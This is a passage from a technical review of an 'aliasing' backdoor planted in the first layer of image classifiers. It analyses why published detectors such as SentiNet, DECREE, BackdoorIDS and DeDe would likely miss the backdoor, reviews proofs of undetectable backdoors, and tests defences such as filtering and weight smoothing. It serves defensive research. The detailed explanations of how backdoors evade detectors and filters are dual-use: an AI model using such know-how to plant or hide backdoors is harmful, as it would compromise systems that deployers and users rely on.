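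A high count alone is weak evidence of a trigger, because a region that covers most of a picture will impose its own class by hiding everything else. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with the region replaced by a meaningless pattern of the same shape, and records how confident the network remains. A small trigger patch is unusual in that the cut-out often fools the network while the meaningless pattern barely lowers its confidence. SentiNet fits a boundary around the results for ordinary pictures and flags any input that falls far enough outside it.

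Wei and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with two backdoored ResNet-18 networks. More than 90 per cent of the inputs with BadNets triggers fell outside the boundary, which confirms that their copy of SentiNet worked. But 99 per cent of the inputs with aliasing triggers fell inside it.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) covers only attacks that stay within one connected region of an image and that an attacker can reuse on other images. An aliasing trigger covers the whole image and works only on the image it was computed for, so it falls outside SentiNet's stated scope.

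The way the backdoor works gives a more specific reason. If an attacker disguises a cat as a dog and the first layer's output exactly matches its output for the dog photograph, Grad-CAM marks the region where the dog's head would be. Pasting that region in the same place on another picture transfers the signal of a dog's head, and should fool the network about as often as a piece of the real dog photograph would. The triggered picture should therefore fall within the boundary that SentiNet drew around ordinary pictures. Wei and colleagues' heat maps are consistent with this account because Grad-CAM marked similar regions in triggered pictures and in their targets.

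The same argument applies to any detector that examines one input at a time and uses only what the network computes after the first layer, since an exact match makes the disguised cat and the real dog identical from that point on. To tell them apart, a detector has to use the pixels as well, or change the input and measure how the network responds.

### How much weight the three tests can bear

Wei and colleagues report Neural Cleanse results for only three combinations of network and dataset, and ABS and SentiNet results for only one each. All of these networks are ResNets, although the attack worked best on vision transformers, and none of the tests involved faces or speech. All three detectors date from 2018 or 2019.

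One missed model is also weak evidence about a detection rate, because a detector that catches half of all aliasing backdoors would miss a single test model half of the time. SentiNet's 99 per cent was measured on many inputs, but they all passed through the same network.

The stronger evidence is that each detector's design explains its failure. Neural Cleanse compares classes, but the edit doesn't favour any class. ABS looks for neurons tied to a class, which the edit doesn't create. SentiNet looks for a dominant local patch, which the trigger doesn't contain. Testing the same detectors on more models would be unlikely to reverse these results.

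### DECREE

Newer detectors can examine a pre-trained model before fine-tuning, without a list of classes. They were designed mostly for self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabeled images, but a developer can also treat an ordinary pre-trained classifier as an encoder by leaving off its last layer.

Feng and colleagues introduced DECREE in 2023 and described it as the first detector of this kind. It relies on their observation that a conventional backdoor gives all triggered pictures nearly the same embedding. They compared the embeddings of 1,024 random pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. Stamping the trigger on every picture raised the average similarity from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

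DECREE looks for the smallest mask and pattern that push the average similarity of stamped pictures above 0.99. If this trigger is less than a tenth of the largest possible size, DECREE reports a backdoor. Across 444 encoders, 333 of them backdoored, its accuracy was between 97.7 and 99.1 per cent, depending on the dataset that supplied the attacker's target. Each scan took 15 to 20 seconds.

Feng and colleagues assume a fixed trigger that works on pictures of every class, and they did not test DECREE on an aliasing backdoor. They tried two attacks that compute a trigger for each input, but these hardly worked on self-supervised encoders, so the results give little evidence about whether DECREE can detect such attacks. They also acknowledge that DECREE may miss triggers that spread over the whole picture. Hou, Li and Yao (2024) tested DECREE on other attacks in *DeDe*, and it missed DRUPE,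 a backdoor designed so that its embeddings blend in with normal ones.

DECREE has one advantage over Neural Cleanse. It compares each encoder with a fixed limit instead of comparing classes within a model, so it could in principle detect a general reduction in trigger size. It would detect an aliasing edit only if the edit reduced the size below that limit.

DECREE would probably miss an aliasing backdoor, though this is a deduction from the design of the edit and only a test could confirm it. Overwriting every pixel that the edited kernels use with the same pattern on all pictures is certain to work as a trigger, because the first layer's output, and therefore the embedding, is then identical for every picture. But under the attacker's neighbour rule the kernels must use at least one pixel in five, so this trigger covers at least 20 per cent of the picture, twice DECREE's limit. A smaller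 pattern might work, since the search needs only near-identical embeddings, but nothing in the edit moves the embeddings of different pictures towards a common point as a conventional backdoor does.

Conventional attackers have to work harder to evade detection. Feng and colleagues trained a backdoor to evade DECREE, and it did, with a trigger size of 0.14. But its success rate on one task fell from 99.9 to 69.9 per cent. If the deduction above is right, an aliasing attacker would evade detection without any such loss.

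### BackdoorIDS

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks an input by gradually covering the picture and tracking how its embedding changes. The method relies on the observation that when a picture contains a conventional trigger, the rest of the picture hardly affects the embedding. Covering parts of the picture therefore changes the embedding little at first. Once enough of the trigger is covered, it stops working, and the embedding changes abruptly to reflect the picture's real content. The embedding of a clean picture changes more smoothly.

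To detect the jump, the method divides the picture into a 16 × 16 grid and covers the squares one after another in random order, until three quarters of them have gone. It computes an embedding at every step. The average cosine distance between the first five embeddings, multiplied by a constant s, gives a radius:

radius = s · (average distance between the first five embeddings).

A clustering algorithm then groups embeddings that lie within this radius of their neighbours. With a conventional trigger, the first five embeddings are almost identical, so the radius is tiny and the later jump in the embeddings splits the sequence into separate clusters. BackdoorIDS reports a backdoor if it finds more than one cluster and a clean result otherwise. Huang and colleagues set s to 5 for small ResNets and to 50 for large pre-trained models.

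The method needs no training and no other pictures. It detected between 83 and 97 per cent of triggered inputs in five tests, including one with a trigger blended across the whole picture. It also flagged between 17 and 28 per cent of clean inputs. If one upload in a thousand carried a trigger, even a 17 per cent rate would produce about 170 false alarms for each triggered upload. A coarser 8 × 8 grid reduced false alarms on one vision transformer from 26 to 7 per cent, but it also lowered detection from 96 to 86 per cent.

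Huang and colleagues did not include the aliasing backdoor among their attacks. BackdoorIDS examines each picture separately, so it does not assume a fixed trigger or a single class, but it does assume that the trigger fails abruptly. An aliasing trigger should fail gradually, because each block of a triggered picture imitates the corresponding block of the target. Covering a few squares removes the imitation only in those squares, just as covering part of the real target photograph would hide only that part.

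The sequence of embeddings should therefore look much like that of an ordinary picture of the target class, which BackdoorIDS would usually pass as clean. The match is not exact, because the edge of a covered square can cut through a block and spoil the match inside it. If these errors accumulated until the network suddenly recognised the source, BackdoorIDS might still detect a jump. The published tests do not show whether it would.

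### DeDe

DeDe, which Hou and colleagues presented at CVPR in 2025, compares a picture with a reconstruction based on its embedding. The defender trains a decoder, a network that tries to redraw the picture from the embedding and a few visible fragments. These fragments make up about 10 per cent of the picture during training but only about 1 per cent during detection, so the decoder then has to rely mainly on the embedding.

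If a trigger makes the encoder represent a cat as an aeroplane, the decoder produces an image unlike the cat. DeDe measures the squared difference between the input and the decoder's image, and flags the input if this error exceeds 1.5 times the average error in training. The training pictures can come from an unrelated public dataset. In one case, training the decoder on 50,000 pictures took a little over an hour on a single graphics card.

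Hou and colleagues tested DeDe on five attacks, none of them an aliasing backdoor. DeDe detected 85 to 100 per cent of triggered inputs and flagged up to 15 per cent of clean ones when its decoder was trained on pictures from the dataset used to plant the backdoor. Huang and colleagues later obtained much weaker results when they ran DeDe with an unrelated dataset. The table compares the two groups' results with unrelated data. Each cell gives the share of triggered inputs detected, then the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged.

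| Attack | DeDe, original test (%) | DeDe, later test (%) | BackdoorIDS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 97.2 / 2.8 | 89.0 / 18.5 | 95.8 / 17.4 |
| DRUPE | 92.1 / 7.9 | 69.9 / 20.9 | 82.8 / 19.2 |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | not tested | 70.2 / 25.3 | 93.1 / 28.4 |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 72.1 / 27.9 | 55.1 / 28.0 | 95.8 / 25.8 |
| BadVision | not tested | 7.0 / 29.7 | 97.0 / 23.8 |

The two groups used different test sets and, for BadCLIP, slightly different transformers, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Huang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. Still, both groups found DeDe weaker on BadCLIP than on the simpler attacks. Huang and colleagues attribute its sharp drop in performance on BadVision to the images, which are complex everyday scenes that a decoder struggles to reconstruct.

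Of the detectors discussed here, DeDe's assumptions best fit the aliasing backdoor. It relies on a mismatch between the pixels and the embedding, which the aliasing attack is designed to create, and does not need a fixed trigger or a favoured class. If a photograph of person A has an embedding that describes person B, the decoder should reconstruct B. The match between the first-layer outputs protects the trigger from SentiNet but not from DeDe, because DeDe also uses the original pixels. The noise in the trigger would increase the reconstruction error further, since a decoder cannot easily reproduce it.

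DeDe might still miss many triggers in practice. The attacker prefers a target that already resembles the source, which reduces the reconstruction error. For the closer of the two athletes' photographs in Wei and colleagues' example, a perfect reconstruction of the target would differ from the triggered picture by roughly 40 of 255 brightness steps at a typical pixel, if the photographs were at FaceNet's input size. If the decoder is usually wrong by that much on clean faces, DeDe could not tell triggered pictures from clean ones.

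These predictions are untested, but testing them would be straightforward because Wei, Hou, Huang and their colleagues have all released their code. A useful experiment would run DeDe and BackdoorIDS on the same triggered pictures. It would also include clean pictures with random noise as strong as the trigger, to check that any alarms come from the backdoor and not just from poor image quality.

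## Inspecting the weights and testing for excess aliasing

Detectors that look for triggers or triggered inputs do so by studying a model's behavior. A defender who has the model file can also inspect its weights, and an aliasing edit must be in the weights of a strided layer. The first layer of a ResNet-50 is small enough to examine weight by weight, but it is hard to know what those weights should look like.

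### The weight histogram

Wei and colleagues tried the simplest inspection, a histogram of the first-layer weights. They took the method from research on watermarks, which developers hide in a network's weights to prove ownership. The backdoored ResNet-50 had a steeper distribution than the network it came from, with more weights close to zero. ViT-S showed the same change, and its peak grew taller as the aliasing intensity increased from 0.8 to 1.0 and 1.2.

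The formula for the edit explains this shape. Written out for a single weight, w′ = wP becomes

w′ⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢⱼ.

The edit splits each original weight wᵢ among its own position and the neighbouring ones, in the proportions given by row i of P. Positions that receive large shares end up with strong weights, and the others with weak ones. An invented example has a kernel of five weights and a matrix that copies the second value of a block into positions 1 and 3, and the fourth value into position 5.

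| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Edited weight | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Three weights drop to zero and two grow, so a histogram of the edited kernel has a tall peak at zero and a longer tail. When the edit combines neighbouring weights with opposite signs, they partly cancel, which adds more values near zero. Wei and colleagues give the same explanation and point out that the kernels of vulnerable image-scaling software also assign very small weights to many pixels.

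A steep histogram does not prove tampering, because a clean model can have one too. Wei and colleagues plotted a second clean ResNet-50, from the GluonCV model library, and found no obvious difference between its weight distribution and the backdoored model's. Training data and training procedure can each change how tightly the weights cluster around zero, even in networks with the same architecture. Wei and colleagues conclude that inspecting weights is not an effective way to detect the backdoor.

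That conclusion is sound for a histogram without a reference, but it rests on one extra clean ResNet-50. For ViT-S, the only comparison is between the backdoored copies and their own original. One counterexample is enough to show that a clean network can look like an edited one, but not how often this happens, so a histogram might still help a defender decide which models to examine first.

A histogram also ignores where each weight sits in the kernel, which matters because the edit helps most when the heavy weights of many kernels fall on the same pixels. A defender could sum the squared weights at each of the 49 positions across all 64 of a ResNet-50's 7 × 7 kernels and check whether a few scattered positions dominate. Wei and colleagues report no test of this kind. Since each kernel has its own resampling matrix, the heavy positions might not coincide closely enough for the test to work.

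### Comparing a copy with its original

The problem is much easier if the defender has a clean version of the edited file to compare against. One exists in Wei and colleagues' threat model, because the attacker starts from a popular public model. They do not report using it as a defence, and the rest of this argument is inferred from how the edit works.

The quickest comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. If a downloaded file has the same hash as the original publisher's file, nobody has edited it. The hashes can also differ because the model was saved in another format or at lower precision, so if they don't match, the defender has to load both models and subtract one first layer from the other.

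An aliasing edit is far too large to be mistaken for a rounding error. Wei and colleagues measured the total change to the first layer as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For the ResNet-50, it rose from 17.2 at an intensity of 0.55 to 23.3 at 1.19, a typical change of 0.18 to 0.24 for each of the layer's 9,408 weights. Of the seven networks they edited at an intensity of about 1, ViT-B/16 had the smallest typical change, about 0.018. Storing a weight of 0.2 at half precision, a common way to shrink a model file, changes it by less than 0.0001.

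Further training is harder to tell apart from an edit because it can also change every weight, but the two should affect the sum of each kernel's weights differently. Each row of P sums to one, so the edit leaves that sum exactly as it was (0.9 in the example above). On smooth inputs, ordinary training tends to push neighbouring weights up or down together, which changes the sum and largely preserves the balance between them. It would therefore be strong evidence of this particular edit if the first layer's individual weights had changed a great deal while every kernel's sum had stayed the same. Full-network fine-tuning after the edit would blur this pattern, though perhaps not erase it.

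The same comparison works on some finished applications. After fixed-feature fine-tuning, the first layer should still match the original exactly, apart from rounding.

A developer who has a trusted original would normally just use it, so the comparison is more useful to a repository that checks uploads described as copies of a known model, or to a company that finds an old download of uncertain origin in a working product. It can also help a developer who wants an adapted version of a model when only a stranger has uploaded that version.

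Sometimes the defender has to judge the suspect model without a clean copy for comparison. The attacker may have trained the model and never released a clean version, or may have lied about where it came from. The original publisher may have withdrawn the file. A matching hash also offers no protection if the publisher is the attacker, or if an intruder replaced the file at its source.

### Testing how easily the first layer yields

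Wei and colleagues describe one test, aliasing inspection, that does not need the original model and gave the most promising detection result in their study. The defender assumes that the suspect model has a backdoor and attacks it with the ordinary trigger calculation. If the first layer has been made easier to manipulate, the attack should work unusually well.

The defender computes triggers for pairs of pictures from different classes, then measures how often the suspect model assigns the altered picture to the target's class. The defender also checks whether the altered picture still looks like the source, either by eye or with a separate clean classifier.

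Wei and colleagues ran the test on clean and backdoored versions of ViT-S and ResNet-50. At the same PSNR, the attack succeeded much more often on the backdoored models. On the clean models, the success rate dropped sharply once the PSNR exceeded 22 decibels. That threshold appears to apply to ViT-S, since their results for ResNet-50 cover only about 17 to 19 decibels.

The altered pictures differed even more clearly between clean and backdoored models. As in the ResNet-18 comparison, pictures made with a clean model showed features of the target, and a separate clean classifier assigned fewer than 40 per cent of them to the source's class, even above 22 decibels. Pictures made with a backdoored model looked like the source with noise added.

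The two results are more informative together, because the attack sometimes succeeds on clean networks too, including about a third of the time on a clean ResNet-18. A defender could count only the pictures that fool the suspect model and in which a clean model still recognises the source. In the main test of ViT-S on Pets, 92 per cent of triggered pictures fooled the backdoored model and a clean model recognised the source in 85 per cent, so at least 77 per cent met both conditions. On a clean ViT-S, the combined figure would be below 40 per cent, because the source was recognised in fewer than 40 per cent of the pictures. The two experiments used different clean classifiers, so the 37-point gap is only a rough guide.

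The test is also quick. Wei and colleagues measured two seconds per trigger for a ResNet-18, so a hundred pairs would take a little over three minutes.

The test is not yet a working detector, because nobody has set a threshold. Wei and colleagues already knew which models were edited when they compared them with clean ones. A defender with one suspect model needs to know what success rate a clean model of that type would show. That rate probably varies a good deal with architecture, input size and training. A threshold that suits a ResNet could raise false alarms on ViT-S, whose patch embedding discards much of each patch even without an edit. The choice of pictures also matters, because a target that resembles the source needs a smaller change.

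The false-positive rate is also unknown, and measuring it would take many clean models of each type. Even if a test flagged none of 50 clean models, the true rate could be as high as about 6 per cent. The detection rate is just as uncertain, particularly for weaker edits such as the one in the face recogniser, which should produce a smaller gap.

They did not test an attacker who prepares for the inspection either. Such an attacker would have fewer options than against most detectors, because the test measures the property that makes the backdoor useful. For images, the search for a trigger also cannot get stuck in a suboptimal solution, because the first layer is linear and the penalty is a squared distance between pixels. An attacker therefore cannot leave the layer easy to manipulate and also stop the defender from discovering it this way. Weakening the edit until the model passes would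 make the attacker's own triggers more visible or less reliable.

A defender who tests only the first layer could still miss an edit, because ResNets also subsample at later layers. The published inspection covers only images. Speech models raise a different problem, because the penalty in their trigger calculation is based on human hearing rather than a simple squared distance.

### Detectors that read other weights

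Several newer studies look for conventional backdoors in the weights. Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 attacks and 17 defences. The attacks were designed to make the triggers hard to see, or to make triggered inputs look normal in the network's internal features. Xu and Koffas found that defences that work on the weights still mitigated the attacks easily, because a small number of prominent neurons carried the backdoor.

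They then built an attack, Grond, to avoid this weakness. It alternates between training the backdoor and pruning the neurons that respond to it most strongly, so that the backdoor spreads through the whole network. Grond withstood the defences better than all 12 earlier attacks. The study shows that weights can reveal a backdoor with an invisible trigger, but that an attacker who controls training can make that evidence much weaker.

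An aliasing edit creates no neurons that recognise a trigger, but it can leave evidence by concentrating a kernel's weights on fewer positions, which can increase the sum of their squares. Two of the defences Xu and Koffas tested use related quantities. CLP prunes channels whose output can change sharply in response to a small change in their input, and FT-SAM fine-tunes the network in a way that shrinks unusually large weights.

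Either method might detect an edited first layer, but the edit gives every kernel in the layer its own matrix. If all the kernels grow by similar amounts, none stands out.

Two fast detectors from 2026 concentrate on the other end of the network. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, introduce DFBScanner, which reads only the weights and biases of the last layer. They start from the training rule for the weights wₜ of the attacker's target class t. For a triggered input, the gradient of the error with respect to those weights is

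(pₜ − 1) · f,

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to class t and f is the list of numbers that reaches the last layer. Early in backdoor training, pₜ is close to zero, so each step adds a multiple of f to wₜ. The target class's weights or bias therefore tend to become abnormal, though in different ways for different attacks. DFBScanner combines several measures of abnormality, such as averages and quartiles, and compares the result with the pattern for clean models.

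DFBScanner detected 97.17 per cent of more than 5,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95 per cent of clean ones. It took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, whereas Neural Cleanse can take more than eight days for a model with 250 classes. Speed matters to repositories that must check thousands of uploads.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces the second detector, HTell. The head is the part of a network that turns its internal description of an input into class scores. HTell feeds random numbers directly into the head and records which classes it outputs. A clean head's outputs should be spread fairly evenly across the classes, whereas a conventional backdoor enlarges the region of the head's input space that leads to the target class, making that class appear too often. HTell detected 99.03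 per cent of more than 6,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11 per cent of more than 700 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model.

DFBScanner never reads the first layer, and HTell uses it only when passing random pictures through the whole network to find the range of numbers the head normally receives. An aliasing edit leaves the last layer of the published file untouched, so DFBScanner must give the edited copy and its original the same result. After fine-tuning, the victim's model has a new last layer, trained on clean pictures, in which the attacker has favoured no class. Both detectors should then flag an edited model about as often as a clean one, which they flagged 1 or 2 per cent of the time in their own tests.

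Their high detection rates are therefore not evidence that this backdoor would be caught. They do show that automatically checking a single layer can be fast enough for a large repository, and comparing first layers should be fast enough too.

### What the proofs of undetectability cover

Researchers have recently studied whether a backdoor can be hidden in the weights so that no detector can find it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this is possible for simple networks with one hidden layer and random weights. Three papers from 2026 go further: *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues), *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa), and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues).

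The test for undetectability gives a detector either a clean model or a backdoored one, chosen by coin flip, with all the weights open to inspection. The detector's advantage measures how much better it does than guessing, from 0 for a guess to 1 for a perfect detector. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if the advantage of every efficient detector shrinks towards zero as the network grows, and statistically undetectable if this also holds for detectors with unlimited computing time.

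| Study | Where the backdoor sits | Claim | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | Fully connected layers at the end | Proof against efficient detectors | A mathematical problem called sparse PCA is hard; the clean model has had random noise added |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | First layer | Proof against all detectors | The first layer is random, fixed and compressing; later layers limit how far they stretch or shrink distances |
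| Eggen and colleagues | Output layer | Conjecture supported by experiments | The defender has no clean model for comparison |

Choudhary and colleagues edit trained image classifiers. If w is the list of weights leading into one neuron, they replace it with

w + η + ξs.

Here η is random noise spread over all the weights, s is a secret direction with only a few nonzero entries, and ξ is a random number. The trigger pushes the network's internal signal along s, and the edited layers pass the signal on to the target class. The clean model in the proof has weights w + η, with the noise but without the secret direction.

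Telling the noisy clean model from the backdoored one is a case of sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a set of random vectors varies equally in all directions or slightly more along one unknown sparse direction. Scaling these vectors and adding them to the weights of a clean network produces the backdoored model if they have such a direction and the noisy clean model if they don't. A good backdoor detector would therefore solve sparse PCA, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do in the relevant range. Knowing w does not help, because subtracting it leaves the same problem.

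The proof concerns networks of growing size and gives no exact figure for a particular network. Choudhary and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and dataset. The attack's average success rate ranged from 61 to 99.6 per cent, and it lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 9.1 points. Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12.

The proof is less relevant to a defender who has the original file, because its clean model has noise added to the weights. Eggen and colleagues object that trained networks do not naturally have this noise. Subtracting the original weights from the backdoored ones would show that someone had changed the file, but not whether they had added only noise or also a backdoor. A defender could reject any altered copy without determining which.

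Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise. They find a direction in the network's internal representation that separates two classes, amplify it in an extra layer, and merge that layer into the output layer. They conjecture, but do not prove, that nobody can tell the amplified direction from one that ordinary training produced. The backdoored network differs from the clean one only in its output layer, so they restrict the claim to cases where a company trains a model for a customer and no clean version is available for comparison.

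Neither result applies to an aliasing backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues leave everything before the fully connected layers unchanged, and Eggen and colleagues change only the output layer. An aliasing edit also has no random noise to hide it. It multiplies existing weights by matrices that an optimiser has chosen, and no one has shown that detecting such matrices is as hard as a known hard mathematical problem.

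The result from Bogdanov and colleagues is closer, because their backdoor sits in the first layer and makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. The attacker picks a secret list z of values +1 and −1, then draws the layer's random weights so that adding z to any input barely changes the output. Without knowing z, finding two inputs whose outputs are this close is infeasible if certain problems from modern cryptography are as hard as researchers believe.

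The conditions exclude the networks that Wei and colleagues attacked. The first layer's weights must be independent random numbers that training never changes, and the layer must turn n input values into far fewer outputs, m. ResNet-50's first layer is trained and outputs more values than it receives. ViT-S's patch embedding compresses its input, but only by half. Up to logarithmic factors, the proof limits a detector's advantage to √(m/n), which is about 0.71 for ViT-S and so guarantees very little secrecy. The attacker's benefit grows roughly as 2^(n/m), a factor of about a million for 20-fold compression but only 4 for ViT-S.

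The secret z also has a different purpose from an aliasing trigger. It produces a changed input that the network treats like the original, but it does not let the attacker make a picture of one person match a chosen picture of another, as an aliasing trigger does.

An aliasing backdoor has no secret, which is the most important difference for detection. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength by comparing how closely the attacker and an outsider with the weights can each make two outputs match. The attacker computes an aliasing backdoor's triggers from the published weights alone, so anyone with those weights can compute equally good ones. A defender can therefore run the attack as a test, as in aliasing inspection. If that test reliably separated edited models from clean ones, it would disprove any claim that the edit is undetectable. The results for ViT-S and ResNet-50 suggest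 that the test might be reliable, but two architectures are too few to establish this.

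## Removing the backdoor or blocking its triggers

A developer who cannot rule out an aliasing backdoor can filter every input before it reaches the model, or change the model's first layer so that triggers stop working. Wei and colleagues tested both approaches, mainly on ViT-S fine-tuned on Pets, where 95 per cent of triggers succeeded without a defence. They tested the filters and one of the changes to the layer against both an unaware attacker, who computes triggers in the usual way, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs triggers to withstand it.

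### Filtering the inputs

An aliasing trigger relies on changes to the pixels that the edited kernels weight most heavily. A filter that makes each pixel depend on its neighbours can undo such changes. Suppose an edited kernel reads only the middle value of each block of three, and an attacker has turned the sequence 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 into

10, 41, 12, 13, 44, 15.

A median filter replaces each value with the median of itself and its two neighbours. The 41 becomes 12 and the 44 becomes 15, so the kernel returns almost the same values as it does for the unaltered sequence.

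Wei and colleagues tested median, random and low-pass filters. The random filter picks a value from each neighbourhood at random, and the low-pass filter removes all detail finer than a set cutoff. The table combines the results from their paper and conference slides.

| Filter | Accuracy (%) | Success, unaware attacker (%) | Success, adaptive attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.16 | 95 | 95 |
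| Median | 93.10 | 2 | 87 |
| Random | 88.58 | 0 | 67 |
| Low-pass, cutoff 100 | 92.78 | 15 | 93 |
| Low-pass, cutoff 30 | 83.89 | 2 | 75 |

The median filter is close to ideal against an unaware attacker and needs no retraining. It reduces the attack's success rate to about chance for 37 classes and lowers accuracy by only 0.06 points, or roughly two of the 3,669 test pictures. But it does little against an adaptive attacker. The random filter works better there, probably because the attacker cannot predict which pixels it will keep, but it lowers accuracy by 4.58 points and two thirds of the adaptive triggers still succeed.

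The paper and the slides seem to report different results for the low-pass filter. In the paper, the adaptive attacker succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time at cutoffs below 40, but the slides show 75 per cent at a cutoff of 30. The paper's figure may be the enhanced success rate, which leaves out target photographs that the model misclassifies. At a cutoff of 30 the model is 84 per cent accurate, so it would misclassify about 16 of 100 target photographs. If all 75 successes came from the other 84, the enhanced rate would be 89 per cent. In that case, much of the fall in the success rate from 95 to 75 per cent comes from the model's own mistakes, and the filter blocks few of the adaptive triggers.

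It is unclear how visible the adaptive triggers were. In the low-pass tests, Wei and colleagues required an average PSNR above 18 decibels, whereas the ordinary triggers in their main test of this model on Pets averaged 23. The average squared change to a picture is about three times as large at 18 decibels as at 23. They also do not report how often a clean model still recognised the source. A filter that forces attackers to use more visible triggers would offer some protection wherever people look at the pictures.

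The adaptive tests also lack a clean model for comparison. Attackers can fool unedited networks too, so the 87 per cent for the median filter doesn't show how much of the attacker's success depends on the backdoor. If a clean ViT-S gave a similar figure, the filter would have neutralised the edit and left only a weakness that ordinary networks share.

Wei and colleagues conclude in the paper that input filtering is inadequate against realistic attackers, who will expect it and can easily guess its settings. In their slides, however, they describe filtering as effective but warn that a stronger attacker still achieves considerable success. The same numbers support both statements. A median filter has so little downside that there is hardly a reason to leave it out, but a developer should not rely on it alone. The tests also do not show how well it works on ResNets, faces or speech.

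### Smoothing the first layer's weights

Weight smoothing blurs the convolution kernels instead of the input images. Convolution is linear, so blurring a kernel has much the same effect on the layer's output as blurring the layer's input. The developer smooths the weights once, before fine-tuning, and the finished application runs at its normal speed.

A simple way to smooth a kernel is to replace each weight with the average of itself and its two neighbours, counting positions outside the kernel as zero. This turns the edited kernel (0, 1, 0) into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the kernel the attacker started from. But it also blurs kernels meant to detect fine detail. The edge kernel (−1, 0, 1) becomes (−1/3, 0, 1/3) and responds only a third as strongly. The kernel (−1, 2, −1), which detects thin lines, becomes (1/3, 0, 1/3) and no longer responds to a line at its centre.

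Wei and colleagues smoothed ViT-S's patch embedding with a low-pass filter at five cutoffs. A lower cutoff means stronger smoothing. The success rates appear to be for models with all layers fine-tuned.

| Cutoff | Accuracy, all layers fine-tuned (%) | Accuracy, only last layer fine-tuned (%) | Success, unaware attacker (%) | Success, adaptive attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 93.65 | 93.21 | 57 | 91 |
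| 4.5 | 92.64 | 92.40 | 28 | 86 |
| 3.0 | 92.37 | 90.46 | 13 | 87 |
| 2.0 | 90.98 | 71.87 | 12 | 31 |
| 1.0 | 88.14 | 35.79 | 9 | 15 |

At cutoffs of 3.0 or higher, smoothing performs like the input filters, stopping most unaware attacks but few adaptive ones. At 2.0, the adaptive attacker's success rate drops from 87 to 31 per cent. This drop is too large to be due to chance, even if the test used only 100 pictures.

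The likely reason is that strong smoothing leaves only coarse patterns for the attacker to use. If the cutoff is measured in cycles across the 16-pixel patch, a kernel smoothed at 3.0 can respond to 29 of the 256 independent patterns in each colour, compared with 13 at 2.0 and 5 at 1.0. The remaining patterns are the broadest variations of light and colour within a patch. To imitate a target, an attacker must change these variations, so the altered picture starts to look like a blurred copy of the target.

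Retraining may also contribute. With only the last layer fine-tuned, accuracy falls to 72 per cent at a cutoff of 2.0, so the later layers evidently cannot use the smoothed signal as it is. Fine-tuning all layers restores most of the accuracy by changing the rest of the network. The attacker's private copy has not had this retraining, so triggers computed on it may fit the victim's model less well. The tests do not separate the effect of retraining from the loss of fine detail.

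A success rate of 31 per cent is still far above chance, but a defence can remove the attacker's advantage without reducing the rate to zero. The ordinary attack succeeded in 32 per cent of cases on an unedited ResNet-18, though that test used a different network and dataset, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Testing the attack on a smoothed copy of a clean ViT-S would show how much of the remaining success comes from the backdoor.

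Wei and colleagues consider smoothing unacceptable for users with limited computing power, because a cutoff low enough to stop an adaptive attacker requires fine-tuning the full network. This objection is sound for the many developers who train only the last layer because they lack the computing power to train more. Developers who can fine-tune the full network can suppress the attack with strong smoothing, but they have to decide whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy.

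With all layers fine-tuned, a clean ViT-S without smoothing reaches 93.76 per cent accuracy on Pets, and the backdoored model smoothed at 2.0 reaches 90.98. The error rate rises from 6.2 to 9.0 per cent, which means about 45 per cent more mistakes. That loss isn't worth accepting in an application that sorts holiday photographs, but it could be in a face recogniser that controls a door, although nobody has reported testing smoothing on faces. A developer who smooths every downloaded model as a precaution would also accept this loss on models that have no backdoor.

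### Retraining or replacing the first layer

Giving the first layer new random weights removes the edit completely, but the lost accuracy is hard to recover. When Wei and colleagues randomised the layer before fine-tuning, the model could not learn the new task. They attribute this to the random first layer making the gradients push the later layers in the wrong direction.

Wei and colleagues then changed the order, fine-tuning the model before randomising its first layer. They trained that layer alone for 100 epochs, then the whole network for another 100. Accuracy on Pets was below 80 per cent after the first 100 epochs. By the end, the ResNet-50 reached about 84 per cent, 7.13 points below a clean model, and the ViT-S reached about 88 per cent, 5.48 points below. Wei and colleagues call this defence impractical and report no attack success rates for the retrained models.

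For ViT-S, smoothing is the better choice on these figures. A cutoff of 1.0 lowers accuracy about as much as retraining the layer, and a cutoff of 2.0 lowers it about half as much. Neither requires 200 extra epochs. The difference is probably due to the amount of training data. Smoothing keeps the coarse part of what the original first layer learned from a huge collection of pictures, while a replacement layer has to learn from 3,680 pictures of cats and dogs.

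A repair that takes less work would be to copy the first layer from a trusted original of the same model. There seems to be no published test of this, so it is a deduction from the threat model that Wei and colleagues assume, in which the attacker changes only the first layer. Copying the original layer into the attacker's file would then restore the original model exactly. Anyone who has the original could simply use it instead, so the repair is mainly useful for an application that is already running, particularly if its training data are no longer available.

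In such an application, the later layers have adapted to the edited layer's output, which the swap should change only slightly on ordinary pictures. After fixed-feature fine-tuning, only the last layer has adapted, and retraining it is quick. After full-network fine-tuning, every layer has adapted a little, so the swap might reduce accuracy more or require brief further training.

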